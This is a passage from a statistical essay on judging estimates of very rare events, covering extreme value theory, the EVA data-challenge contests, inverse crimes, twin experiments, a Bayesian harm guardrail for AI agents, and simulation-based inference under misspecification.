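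All this assumes that the test data are new to the algorithm. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) drops that assumption because developers of large AI models often cannot guarantee it. If the evaluator sees only the model's answers on the test set, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small number of inputs account for nearly all cases. Otherwise, a model that memorised the test set might do badly everywhere else. Test worlds have an advantage because the tester can simulate new data after training.

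### Extreme value theory

Engineers do publish estimates of 1-in-10,000-year floods from records of a century or so. Their main tool is extreme value theory, which gets past the impossibility theorems by assuming that the tail is regular. The analyst picks a high threshold *u* and looks only at the amounts by which observations exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, including most of the familiar continuous ones, these excesses come closer and closer to a single family as the threshold rises. This is the generalised Pareto distribution. Among observations above *u*, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is then approximately

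(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* determines how spread out the excesses are, and the shape *ξ* determines how quickly the tail falls off. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes exp(−*y*/*σ*), an exponential tail. A positive shape gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, and a negative shape gives a tail that ends *σ*/|*ξ*| above the threshold. The two earlier flood worlds belong to this family. With the threshold at zero, the exponential world has a shape of 0 and a scale of 1, and the heavier-tailed world has a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 0.8.

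Assuming regularity makes extrapolation possible because three numbers then describe the whole tail: the scale, the shape and how often the water exceeds the threshold. Every moderately high flood is evidence about all three, and so about much larger floods. The analyst has excluded World B from the earlier argument by assumption, without any data against it.

The answer depends heavily on the tail's shape. Suppose a river exceeds 3 metres in one year in ten, the scale is half a metre, and the wall is 8 metres high.

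| Shape *ξ* | Yearly chance of a flood over the wall |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | None, because 8 metres is the upper limit |
| 0 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,400 |

A record of 1,000 years would contain about 100 floods above the threshold. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√100, or a little over 0.1, so an estimate of 0.05 would be compatible with every row of the table. Even if we assume regularity, 1,000 years of excellent data may therefore show only that the risk is between zero and 1 in 2,400. Halving the standard error would take a record four times as long.

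Choosing a threshold is also difficult, because the mathematics guarantees a good approximation only as the threshold approaches the top of the distribution, and a higher threshold leaves fewer data. Padoan and Rizzelli (2023) study how fast the approximation improves. Moriyama (2021), in *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum*, compared estimators with and without a limiting formula. In some very light-tailed cases, only the estimator without the formula converged on the truth.

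Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, tested these methods on 10,560 years of simulated weather for the contiguous United States, generated with ACE2, an AI model that imitates the climate. The simulated record is long enough to read the 1-in-1,000-year rainfall at each location directly from it and compare that value with the methods' predictions.

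Fits to the 499 wettest days at each location matched those readings closely. Lower thresholds gave rainfall levels that were somewhat too high. The most common method, which uses the wettest day of each year, overestimated badly, especially in places with the most extreme rain. The 499-day fits also matched at the 1-in-10,000-year level. At that level, each location's reading depends on about one day, so the agreement is persuasive only because it recurs across many locations.

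These results are useful to anyone who fits such models, and nobody could have obtained them from real records, because a century of rainfall has only about five days above the threshold that worked well. Paciorek and Cooley also found that the estimated shapes fell as the threshold rose. At the 499-day threshold, 56 per cent of the estimates were negative, whereas studies of shorter records have usually found positive ones. One explanation is that short records force analysts to use low thresholds, which let in ordinary storms that behave differently from the worst ones. Another is that the simulated weather differs from real weather in the tail. The simulation cannot show which is right, and Paciorek and Cooley state that their conclusions assume the AI model mimics real weather well.

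### New mechanisms

The river in the table could also have an old dam upstream, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of collapsing and sending a 15-metre wave down the valley. Rain causes all the other floods, and their tail has a shape of 0. The dam holds throughout about 90 per cent of 1,000-year records, so those records contain only rain floods. For a 12-metre wall, a fit to such a record with the correct shape for rain gives a yearly risk of 1 in 660 million. Even a shape of 0.2, near the upper end of what the record would allow, gives about 1 in 21,000, which is still below the true risk of 1 in 10,000.

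The dam need not violate the limit theorem, since excesses above the highest rain flood might approach a different generalised Pareto distribution that describes waves from collapsing dams. But the analyst has no data at those heights, so the estimate requires a stronger assumption, that whatever produces floods just above the threshold also produces the floods that top the wall. Different types of storm cause a milder version of the same problem. Raising the threshold can remove the ordinary storms from the data, but this helps only if the dangerous type has already occurred often enough to leave sufficient data.

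Test worlds are well suited to measuring performance when the tail is assumed to be regular. For any chosen tail shape, the tester can measure bias and coverage, as in the first flood example, and find out how high the threshold should be. Organisers can test human specialists in the same way, as they did in the Utopia contest with data from an invented country. The tester can also make the tail approach its limiting shape slowly, which is a fair and demanding test of a method that is meant to choose its own threshold.

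The tester can also simulate the dam, but an estimator that receives only water levels must then fail often, either in the world with the dam or in the same world without it. This failure follows from the two-worlds argument and is not evidence about the estimator's quality. The test becomes informative if the estimator also receives a survey of the valley, because a good estimator would react to the dam and a poor one might ignore it.

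A simulated test cannot establish that a real tail is regular, because the tester chose any regularity in the simulation. Real data can sometimes refute the assumption of regularity, for instance if the dam collapses during the record, but they can support it only within the range they cover. After 1,000 years without a flood over the 12-metre wall, the record by itself puts the yearly risk below 3 in 1,000. Lowering that figure to 1 in 660 million, a factor of about two million, depends on the assumption that rain floods are the only kind. On a real river, engineers can check much of that assumption by inspecting the valley for dams, unstable slopes and places where ice might jam. It is unclear what they would inspect for a catastrophe with no known mechanism.

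## Contests in which experts estimated rare events with a hidden truth

Even for a well-surveyed river, an analyst using extreme value theory has to choose a threshold, decide which conditions affect the tail and judge how wide the interval should be. Two specialists can therefore apply the same theory to the same record and get very different answers. A simulation study that runs only the formula doesn't test the analyst's choices. Before the Extreme Value Analysis (EVA) conferences of 2023 and 2025, organisers tested analysts and formulas together by giving teams of specialists a dataset, withholding the true answers and scoring the estimates.

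### An invented country

Rohrbeck, Simpson and Tawn, in *EVA (2023) Conference Data Challenge*, describe a contest they set in an invented country called Utopia. They told the seven teams that no knowledge of any environmental process on Earth applied there. A Utopian year has 300 days, and the teams received 70 years of daily data for the capital and one island, and 50 years for another island. There were four tasks:

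1. For each of 100 sets of weather conditions in the capital, estimate the level that an environmental variable exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000, and give an interval with a 50 per cent chance of containing it.
2. Estimate the capital's overall 1-in-200-year level for use in designing defences. Errors within 1 per cent cost nothing. Beyond that, an estimate that was too low cost nine times as much as one that was too high by the same amount.
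3. For an island with three towns, estimate the probability that all three exceed a high level on the same day, and the probability that two exceed an even higher level while the third stays below its median.
4. For an island with 50 sites, estimate the probability that all 50 exceed their design levels on the same day, under two different design standards.

The organisers had written the program that generated the data, but they still needed a lot of computation to find the true answers. For the capital, they simulated 30 million values for each of the 100 sets of conditions and combined these with the exact formula for the tail. They simulated another 50 million days to find the 200-year level. For the three towns, they generated 20,000 datasets, each as long as the one the teams received (420 million days in all), and got probabilities of 5.38 and 2.98 in 100,000.

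The true probabilities of the two events at the 50 sites were 8.4 × 10⁻²³ and 5.4 × 10⁻²⁵, too small to estimate by simulating the events and counting them. The more likely event would happen about once in 40 billion billion Utopian years. The organisers instead used formulas for the joint probability within each cluster of sites, given a few hidden variables that linked the clusters, and averaged the results over 250,000 random draws of those variables.

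### How the seven teams did

The table gives each team's rank on each task and how many of its 100 intervals for the capital contained the true level. A team with perfectly calibrated intervals would expect 50 to do so.

| Team | Intervals containing the truth | Rank, 100 conditions | Rank, 200-year level | Rank, three towns | Rank, 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yalla (overall winner) | 36 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
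| SHSmultiscale | 41 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| genEVA | 30 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Yahabe | 36 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Uniofbathtopia | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Lancopula Utopiversity | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Wee Extremes | 64 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Six of the seven teams were overconfident. If the 100 results were independent, a team with a correct method would score between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time, and only SHSmultiscale scored in that range. But each team fitted one model to one record, so its errors tend to be correlated, and a team with a correct method could miss the range if the record was unrepresentative. The scores of 3 and 6 are easier to explain, because those two teams' estimates were badly biased.

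The genEVA team's estimates were the best centred on the truth, but its intervals were too narrow. Most teams measured their uncertainty by refitting their models to many artificially varied versions of the data. Rohrbeck and colleagues found that teams that generated these versions partly from their own fitted model got narrower intervals than teams that resampled the actual data. Generating data from the fitted model assumes that the model is nearly right, and the organisers had deliberately made the truth too complicated for that assumption to hold.

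All seven teams started the first task from the same family of tails, the generalised Pareto distribution, yet their results differed widely, which the organisers found very revealing. The organisers had used that family too. Given the day's conditions, the capital's variable followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly above 112, with a shape of about −0.10, so the contest could not test whether assuming such a tail is safe. The island tasks could not test this either, because the organisers told the teams the exact distribution at each site and asked only how the sites were connected. The tasks for the capital tested the rest of the analyst's work, such as choosing a threshold and working out which of eight weather variables mattered. Two teams did this so badly that they missed more than 90 of the 100 levels, even though they had assumed the right family.

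For the three towns, the answers depended mainly on how closely extremes in one town went with extremes in the others. Each town exceeds the level in the first question on about 1 day in 400. All three would exceed it together on 1 day in 66 million if the towns were unrelated, and on 1 day in 400 if they always moved together. The true figure was 1 day in 19,000. Most teams underestimated both probabilities, even though the first required little extrapolation, since a record of 21,000 days would contain that event about once on average. The team Uniofbathtopia won this task with a model that made strict assumptions about how extremes can be linked, which the organisers note happened to be correct. The same team came last on the first task, where it had pooled days with similar conditions too crudely.

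The most surprising success was on the 50-site problem. The logarithms of the teams' estimates were centred on the true values, even though the organisers think these probabilities are smaller than any previously estimated with extreme value methods. The scoring rule makes the ranking less informative than this suggests. For a very small true probability *p*, the penalty is about 6.7*p* for an estimate ten times too high, but only about 5.9*p* for one a thousand times too low. This is a poor way to judge estimates of catastrophe risk, where underestimates are a serious concern, and it is the opposite of the rule for the 200-year level, which penalised underestimates more.

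Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Apart from Yalla, teams that did well on the three towns tended to do worse on the 50 sites. The organisers saw no particular reason for this, though they suggest that simple methods may have been enough for three towns but not for 50 sites. Seven teams are too few to establish such a pattern, and with Yalla included, the rank correlation between the two tasks is −0.36, which could easily be chance. Yalla's consistency is also limited evidence of general skill, because if every ranking had been random, there would still have been roughly a one in five chance that some team would finish with a total as good as Yalla's.

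### Rain from a climate simulator

The 2025 contest replaced the invented formulas with simulated weather from LENS2, a set of climate model runs. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (2024) describes the model, which simulates interacting atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice. Each run simulates the same planet from different starting conditions. The organisers took daily rainfall from 25 neighbouring grid points around Asheville, North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene caused catastrophic flooding. They hid the location and converted the rainfall to an invented unit, the Leadbetter.

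Each team received four runs of 165 years, or 660 years in all, and had to estimate how often three events happen per run:

- widespread rain, when all 25 locations exceed 1.7 Leadbetters on the same day;
- intense rain, when at least 6 locations exceed 5.7 on the same day;
- persistent rain, when at least 3 locations exceed 5 for two or more days in a row.

The four runs contained no widespread rain, no intense rain and one case of persistent rain. The organisers calculated the true answers by counting the events in 50 runs, including those four. *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework* (Campbell, Grolmusova and colleagues, 2026) gives these answers as 0.24, 0.20 and 0.24 events per run, or 12, 10 and 12 events in 8,250 simulated years. Each event therefore happens about once in 700 or 800 years, and four runs, which cover 660 years, would typically contain roughly one of each.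 An engineer who estimates a 10,000-year flood from a century of data has to extrapolate much further.

The true answers were also less exact than Utopia's. Twelve events in 50 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.42 per run for the underlying rate. A team that knew the simulator's exact rate could therefore still have missed the official answer by a wide margin.

de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, explain how they won with a very simple model. They turned each event into a question about a single daily number. Widespread rain, for example, happens when the lowest of the 25 readings exceeds 1.7. They then assumed that the excesses over a high threshold are exponential, which fixes the shape of the tail at zero, and let the scale vary with the season.

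The hard part was choosing the threshold, which de Vilmarest and Wintenberger did with a betting game. For each candidate threshold, the fitted model generates its highest values, and the analyst compares them with the highest values in the record, working up from the third highest to the highest. At each step, an imaginary gambler uses the model's earlier errors to bet on whether its next value will be too high or too low. The gambler gets rich if the model always errs in the same direction, but gains nothing on average if the errors are unpredictable, so the best threshold is the one that leaves the gambler with the least money. Based on this game, they fitted the model for intense and persistent rain to only the most extreme 1 day in 2,000, or about 120 days.

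The game is a clever way to test extrapolation without seeing the answer, but it isn't a severe test in Mayo's sense. Its inventors calculated that three rounds can detect a consistent error of 0.5 Leadbetters only if the analyst accepts up to a 50 per cent chance of rejecting a good model. For widespread rain, they rejected the thresholds selected using the game because a standard plot made them look bad, and submitted 0.12, half the true figure. The rejected thresholds would have given 0.26 and 0.22, both closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the game's result for that event changed when they played five rounds instead of three.

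Four other teams have published the estimates they submitted. Yadav and Hazra (2026), in *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation*, counted how often milder versions of each event occurred and extended the trend to the target level. Two teams fitted generalised Pareto tails to single daily numbers, as the winners did, but estimated the shape from the data: Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, and Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*. Campbell and colleagues modelled all 25 locations together. The table gives the four teams' estimates per run, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

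| | Widespread rain | Intense rain | Persistent rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the 50 runs | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Yadav and Hazra | 0.33 (0.03–0.98) | 0.34 (0.18–0.75) | 0.25 (0.09–0.57) |
| Boulin and Haufs | 0.13 (0.019–0.238) | 0.44 (0.206–0.675) | 0.31 (0.129–0.500) |
| Healy and colleagues | 0.21 (0.146–0.273) | 0.07 (0.040–0.108) | 0.07 (0.035–0.105) |
| Campbell and colleagues | 5.06 (3.51–5.78) | 0.44 (0.23–0.64) | 0.21 (0.08–0.26) |

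Eleven of the twelve estimates are within a factor of four of the truth, and seven are within a factor of two, but only six of the twelve intervals contain the true frequency. Three of those six belong to Yadav and Hazra, whose intervals were so wide that they ranked only seventh, fifth and fifth. Some of the other intervals would have been too narrow even for someone who knew the true rate. For example, if the true rate of widespread rain were known to be 0.24, the frequency in 50 runs would still vary by chance between about 0.12 and 0.38. The interval from Healy and colleagues is only half that wide, so it contained the answer partly by luck. The winners did allow for chance variation.

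Campbell and colleagues could have caught the worst estimate, 5.06 events per run, without help from the organisers. It implied about 20 days of widespread rain in their four runs, but they had seen none. Smaller modelling choices also changed estimates a great deal. When Healy and colleagues let the tail's shape vary by month for intense rain, their estimate rose from 0.07 to more than 0.6. They thought that unrealistic and went back to a constant shape, but the truth lay between the two estimates.

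Yadav and Hazra ranked first for persistent rain with an estimate of 0.25, which is also the result of dividing the one observed case by the four runs. The organisers scored estimates by squared error, so for intense rain an answer of zero would have beaten both estimates of 0.44. No one would want to certify an estimator that gave that answer, because it treats a 1-in-800-year storm as impossible.

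### What the simulator adds and what it leaves out

In the 2025 contest, the rainfall came from equations for air, water and heat, so nobody had chosen the shape of its tail and nothing guaranteed that a generalised Pareto distribution would describe its extremes. Some of the teams' success is therefore evidence for that assumption, which Utopia could not test. The evidence is modest, because the events were only just beyond the record. For widespread rain, the winners' exponential tail gave 0.12, and the much heavier tails that Boulin and Haufs fitted gave 0.13. Since such different tails gave similar answers at this distance, the contest provides little evidence about which one to use further out, where the choice can change the answer a hundredfold.

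The contest also guaranteed that the visible record was representative of what the teams had to predict, because the hidden runs came from the same simulator as the four visible runs and covered the same period, 1850 to 2014. Real planners have no such guarantee, so someone has to argue that a river's next century will resemble its last.

The simulated rain may not resemble real rain. The simulator's grid cells are about 100 km across, so each figure averages over an area far larger than a single downpour. *Precipitation extremes and depth-duration-frequency under internal climate variability* (2018) used an earlier set of runs from the same family of models and adjusted the rainfall to match observations, noting that climate simulations need such corrections before they are used to assess impacts. Every team faced the same simulated rain, so this doesn't make the contest unfair, but a method's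 success in the contest doesn't show that it would do well on rain gauge data.

A physical simulator can produce combinations of weather that nobody planned, which partly answers the objection that a test world contains only what its designer put in. But however many times it runs, it won't produce events it doesn't model, such as a burst dam.

### Hidden answers and outside testers

Gentzel and colleagues complained that the people who design a method usually design its test as well. A contest separates the two roles and prevents entrants from trying many versions and reporting the best one. After the contest, Campbell and colleagues corrected for seasonal patterns, among other changes, and their estimate for widespread rain fell from 5.06 to between 0.22 and 0.52, depending on the run. The corrections are sensible, and they report the original figures openly. But they already knew the answer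 was 0.24 when they made the changes, so the new figures are much weaker evidence about the method than the old ones.

Entrants adapt to the scoring rule even when the answers are hidden. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger say that they narrowed their intervals from 95 to about 92 per cent because the rule rewarded narrowness, and that rounding to multiples of 0.02, as the true frequencies had to be, also helped them win. In 2023 the organisers asked to see teams' code because they foresaw that a team could score exactly 50 by submitting 50 absurdly wide intervals and 50 absurdly narrow ones.

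Organisers and entrants can also think alike. In Utopia, the organisers varied the links between sites partly because their own published work used the standard formulas so often that a team might have recognised them. A blind test of this kind also works only once. The organisers have since published Utopia's data and formulas, so it can no longer serve as a blind test of new methods.

Both contests used a single dataset, which is a poor way to measure coverage. Contests in other fields measure it better. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (2025) describes a particle physics contest whose organisers wanted intervals that contained the truth 68.27 per cent of the time. They reran the entries on fresh simulated data and compared the three finalists over 1,000 trials of 100 experiments each. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes a contest in estimating treatment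 effects, which measured coverage over 7,700 datasets. Extreme value contests could also use many datasets if teams submitted programs instead of answers, but that would remove much of the human judgement that made the 2023 results revealing.

Hidden answers are most useful when the hidden data come from a new source. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) describes a contest in which 111 teams wrote programs to detect a parasitic disease from heart recordings. The median score fell by 1.4 per cent on hidden data from the same source as the validation set, and by 15 and 64 per cent on hidden data from two other sources. Both EVA contests resemble the same-source test, because the teams' data and the true answers came from the same program or simulator.

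### What each side can claim

Defenders of tests with known answers can point out that experts' intervals were too narrow in both contests. Failing a test counts against an estimator in reality if the real problem is at least as hard as the test, which is plausible here. Real analysts usually have about a century of data, not 660 years, and their climate is changing. However, they can use physical knowledge, whereas the contestants in Utopia could not and faced a truth that the organisers had made unusually complicated. The 2025 teams at least knew that their data were rainfall, but half of their published intervals still missed the true value.

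The successes support only the claim that specialists with several centuries of representative data can usually estimate the frequency of a 700-year storm to within a factor of four, which is useful for designing drains and flood walls. The 50 sites in Utopia offer limited evidence that specialists can estimate far smaller probabilities, because the teams knew the exact distribution at each site and the same formulas governed moderate and extreme days. A sceptic would not assume that an unprecedented catastrophe follows the same formulas as moderate events.

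Seven teams shared the designers' assumption about the capital's tail, yet their intervals contained the truth anywhere from 3 to 64 times out of 100, depending on the team. The sceptic will find this spread harder to explain, because if test worlds only returned their designers' assumptions, all seven teams should have done well. The contest measured real differences in the analysts' choices, although it could not measure whether the shared assumption was true.

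These results give a regulator good reason to treat a published 95 per cent interval for a familiar kind of flood as too narrow, although two contests are not enough to determine how much to widen it. The results cannot be used to correct estimates for a catastrophe with an unknown mechanism, because every event the teams had to estimate came from a process already reflected in their data.

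## When the test world shares the estimator's assumptions, and when it does not

In Utopia, the organisers drew the capital's extremes from the same family of tails that all seven teams then fitted, so even a perfect score could not have shown that this family suits a real river. Researchers who work on inverse problems call the extreme form of this match an "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, a solver works backwards from measurements to their cause, as a medical scanner does when it reconstructs the inside of a body from signals recorded outside it. The solver uses a forward model to predict the measurements that any given cause would produce, and searches for the cause whose predicted measurements fit best. A developer commits an inverse crime by using that same forward model to simulate the measurements on which the solver is tested.

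### The inverse crime

If the simulation and the solver share a mistaken model, the mistake cancels out in the test. Suppose a solver works out the depth of a buried object from the time an echo takes to return. It assumes that sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but the speed in the real ground is 1,600. If the developer simulates an echo from 30 metres down with the same wrong speed, the echo takes 0.04 seconds and the solver converts that back to exactly 30 metres, so the test doesn't reveal the error however many echoes the developer simulates. A real echo from that depth takes 0.0375 seconds, and the solver puts the object at 28.1 metres.

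Wirgin's *The inverse crime* (2004) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that matched tests are trivial and that the program simulating the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver". *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a guide to imaging with electric currents, accepts a matched test as a natural first step but recommends moving on to an independent model, or at least dividing the simulated body into a finer mesh of cells than the solver uses. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that changing the mesh is not enough. The noise, the way the surface scatters light and the way shapes are represented should also differ between the simulation and the solver, because matched tests make solutions look much too certain and exaggerate how much detail they can resolve.

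Some recent checks are mild by that standard. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes an AI solver for problems such as seismic imaging. Its developers trained it on waves simulated with one numerical scheme, then tested it on waves from lower-order schemes. This test can show whether the solver depends on quirks of the numerical method, but the physics stays the same.

Wirgin partly defends matched tests, in which the simulated data come from the solver's own model. He considers a solver that locates a mirror from the wave it reflects. Even in a matched test, the solver finds infinitely many answers, because moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection of a single-frequency wave unchanged. The test exposes this ambiguity, and adding a second frequency removes it. Matched tests are therefore a good way to look for faults in the method itself, but passing one is weak evidence about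 anything outside the model.

The match can also arise by accident. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) examined programs that reconstruct MRI images from incomplete measurements. Developers often lack raw measurements, so they download finished images and calculate what the scanner might have recorded. Many scanners have already enlarged those images by padding the measurements with zeros, which leaves the genuine ones in the centre, where the usual sampling patterns are densest. A test that nominally used 17 per cent of the measurements could in effect use 38 per cent of the genuine ones. With a common amount of padding, the measured error of three standard algorithms fell by 26 to 42 per cent, although the algorithms were no better.

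### Identical and fraternal twins

Weather and ocean researchers face the same problem when they test data assimilation, the practice of correcting a running simulation with observations. In a "twin experiment", they treat one simulation as the truth, take artificial observations from it and feed them to a second simulation. They then measure how much closer the second simulation gets to the truth. In an identical-twin experiment, both simulations use the same model and differ only in things like their starting state and winds. Fraternal twins use the same type of model with different settings, such as spatial resolution or approximations for small-scale physics. Nonidentical twins use two different models.

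Yu, Fennel and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments*, measured how much the results are inflated when the test world shares the forecasting model's assumptions. They simulated the Gulf of Mexico for six months, correcting the simulation weekly with artificial satellite readings of the sea's height and surface temperature. The simulated true ocean came from either the forecasting model or a different ocean model. The table shows how much the satellite readings reduced the average error, compared with a simulation without observations.

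| | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface height | 59% | 51% |
| Temperature | 45% | 29% |
| Salinity | 21% | 11% |
| Currents | 46% | 25% |

For salinity and currents, the match nearly doubled the apparent benefit. The distortion was smallest for sea surface height, which the satellites observed directly, and larger for quantities the model had to infer. This is a problem for tests of catastrophe estimates, because an estimator has to infer the tail from ordinary years.

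The match also distorted comparisons, so anyone planning an observing system from the identical-twin results would have undervalued instruments lowered deep into the water. When Yu and colleagues added readings from these instruments, the reduction in salinity error rose from 11 to 23 per cent with nonidentical twins, but only from 21 to 27 per cent with identical ones.

A check on realism did not reveal any of this. Other researchers had recommended that a simulation should drift from the artificial truth about as fast as it drifts from the real ocean. The real rate was 0.042 centimetres of sea height per day, compared with 0.040 for the identical twin and 0.048 for the nonidentical twin, so the more misleading set-up looked slightly more realistic. The nonidentical results may also be too optimistic, because the forecasting model took its boundary conditions from the model that supplied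 the truth, though Yu and colleagues report that those results resemble what they got with real observations.

### A bound on harm and the experiments behind it

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved the bound on harm mentioned earlier, which concerns the true theory and not just the posterior. They compare their method to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, the true risk cannot be higher. So that it can still act, the committee can ignore members whose theories the data have made very implausible, provided it doesn't ignore the one who is right.

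The central assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. Call that weight *w*. The proof then uses a general fact about posteriors. However long the data continue, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below *δw* is at most *δ*. The guardrail therefore works as follows:

1. Sort the theories by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
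3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives, and block the action if it exceeds a threshold.

If *α* is smaller than *δw*, the true theory stays on the shortened list at all times with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. Whenever the true theory is on the list, the highest estimate there is at least the true risk. A simpler version covers independent observations from a fixed source. It uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and it is guaranteed to work once there is enough data, though the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

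In the earlier example, theory B put the chance of harm at 1 in 100 and started with about a thousandth of the total weight. With *δ* at 5 per cent, *α* must be below about 1 in 20,500. After the data, B's weight is 1 per cent, so the guardrail keeps B and gives the correct answer, 1 in 100, whereas averaging gave 1 in 10,000. But the guardrail would also keep a theory with a weight of 1 in 10,000 that predicts certain harm from every action, and would then block them all. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. The user must also choose *α* without knowing *w*, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the list omits B, the guardrail gives 1 in a million and the theorem does not apply.

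Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known pattern of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden pattern determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and random noise is added to each reward. If any reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the run ends. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden patterns and updates the weights after each reward, for up to 25 rounds. For comparison, one guardrail used the posterior average and another used the true pattern, which is hidden from the agent.

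Over 10,000 runs, when *α* was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When *α* was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior average. In a separate check with no guardrail blocking actions, the estimates exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires. But with a large *α*, most of the overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When an arm's true risk was 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low.

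The true theory was on the agent's list in every run, because the program drew the hidden pattern from the same 1,024 patterns, each with a probability equal to its prior weight. In the terms of the ocean studies, this is an identical-twin experiment. Simulation-based calibration also draws the truth from the estimator's own prior. Bengio and colleagues relaxed one assumption by running the simpler guardrail on data that were not independent, and it remained very cautious. The experiments are good evidence about how the method behaves when its main assumption holds and how much reward the agent gives up by being cautious, but not that a list of theories about the real world would contain the truth.

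A small change to the test world would break its match with the estimator's assumptions. Suppose a fault makes one arm explode 1 time in 20 whatever the reward, and this arm has none of the ten features. Under all 1,024 theories, its average reward is zero and its risk of explosion is roughly 1 in 50,000, so that is also the highest estimate on any shortened list. The true risk is about 2,500 times as high. Changing *α* would not help, because no theory includes the fault.

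Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the prior gives the true theory no weight. An observer believes that a coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, say, but the coin is fair. After 45 heads and 55 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the posterior favours the 30 per cent theory by about 4,800 to 1. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings forever between equally strong confidence in each theory. If heads meant harm, a guardrail that dropped theories with less than 1 per cent of the posterior weight would put the risk at 30 per cent after those 100 tosses, when it was really 50 per cent.

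### Networks that learn from a simulator

To use such a guardrail on real problems, developers would probably have to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Scientists already do something similar in neural simulation-based inference. They choose simulator settings at random, generate data from each choice and train a network to infer a probability distribution over the settings from the data. When they give the network real data, it returns an approximate posterior almost instantly.

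Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022) pointed out in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* that the studies that established these methods had tested them only on data from the simulator used to train them. When Cannon and colleagues tested the methods on data that did not match the simulator, performance could deteriorate badly, and none of the remedies they tried worked in every case.

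The two flood worlds show that a tester who checks only the average river level can miss a severe failure at the extremes. Suppose someone trains a network on records from exponential worlds and it learns the posterior perfectly. In an exponential world, its 95 per cent intervals contain the river's true average level 95 per cent of the time. In the heavier-tailed world, that falls to about 88 per cent, which a tester might accept. But coverage of the 1-in-10,000-year level falls from 95 per cent to practically zero. For a record that averages 1 metre, the interval for that level runs from about 7.6 to 11.3 metres, while the true level is 21.2 metres.

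An exact calculation with the wrong model would make the same mistake. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that as data accumulate, conventional Bayesian methods at least settle on an interpretable wrong answer, namely the settings that bring the model closest to the truth. Neural networks can add their own error, because real data may be unlike anything they were trained on. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) found that the standard neural method gave misleading and erratic posteriors on deliberately mismatched examples. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that one common type of network is particularly vulnerable, because its training objective amplifies errors in the tail.

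In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), the standard method performed well on an epidemic model when the data came from exactly the simulator it had learned from. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compares a network's answers with those of a slower, well-established method. The answers were essentially equal when the data matched the model the network was trained on, but differed considerably when the data did not.

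That comparison matters for a system like Scientist AI, because developers could use test worlds to check how accurately its Predictor *Q* computes the posterior *P*ₙ. If *Q* learns to approximate *P*ₙ on simulated data, it may match *P*ₙ closely there but diverge from it on real data unlike the simulations. Passing a test on matched data therefore supports the claim that *Q* is accurate on data that resemble the simulations, but not on other data.

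The same 2024 paper proposes a partial remedy, an alarm that warns users when real data look unlike the simulated data. The alarm is useful, but it can detect only differences that appear in the data. In the valley with the old dam, nine out of ten 1,000-year records contain only rain floods, and a network trained on rain floods would not flag them as unusual.

### A nearly correct equation

Some researchers deliberately make the test world differ from the estimator's model, to find out how much a known error in the model matters. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) used a very small error in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. In their example, a forecaster predicts the fish population of a pond, written as a fraction *x* of its maximum. The forecaster's equation gives the next value as *L* = 4*x*(1 − *x*). The true next value is slightly lower, and their formula for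 it simplifies to *L* − 0.02*L*(1 − *L*), so a one-step prediction is never off by more than 0.005.

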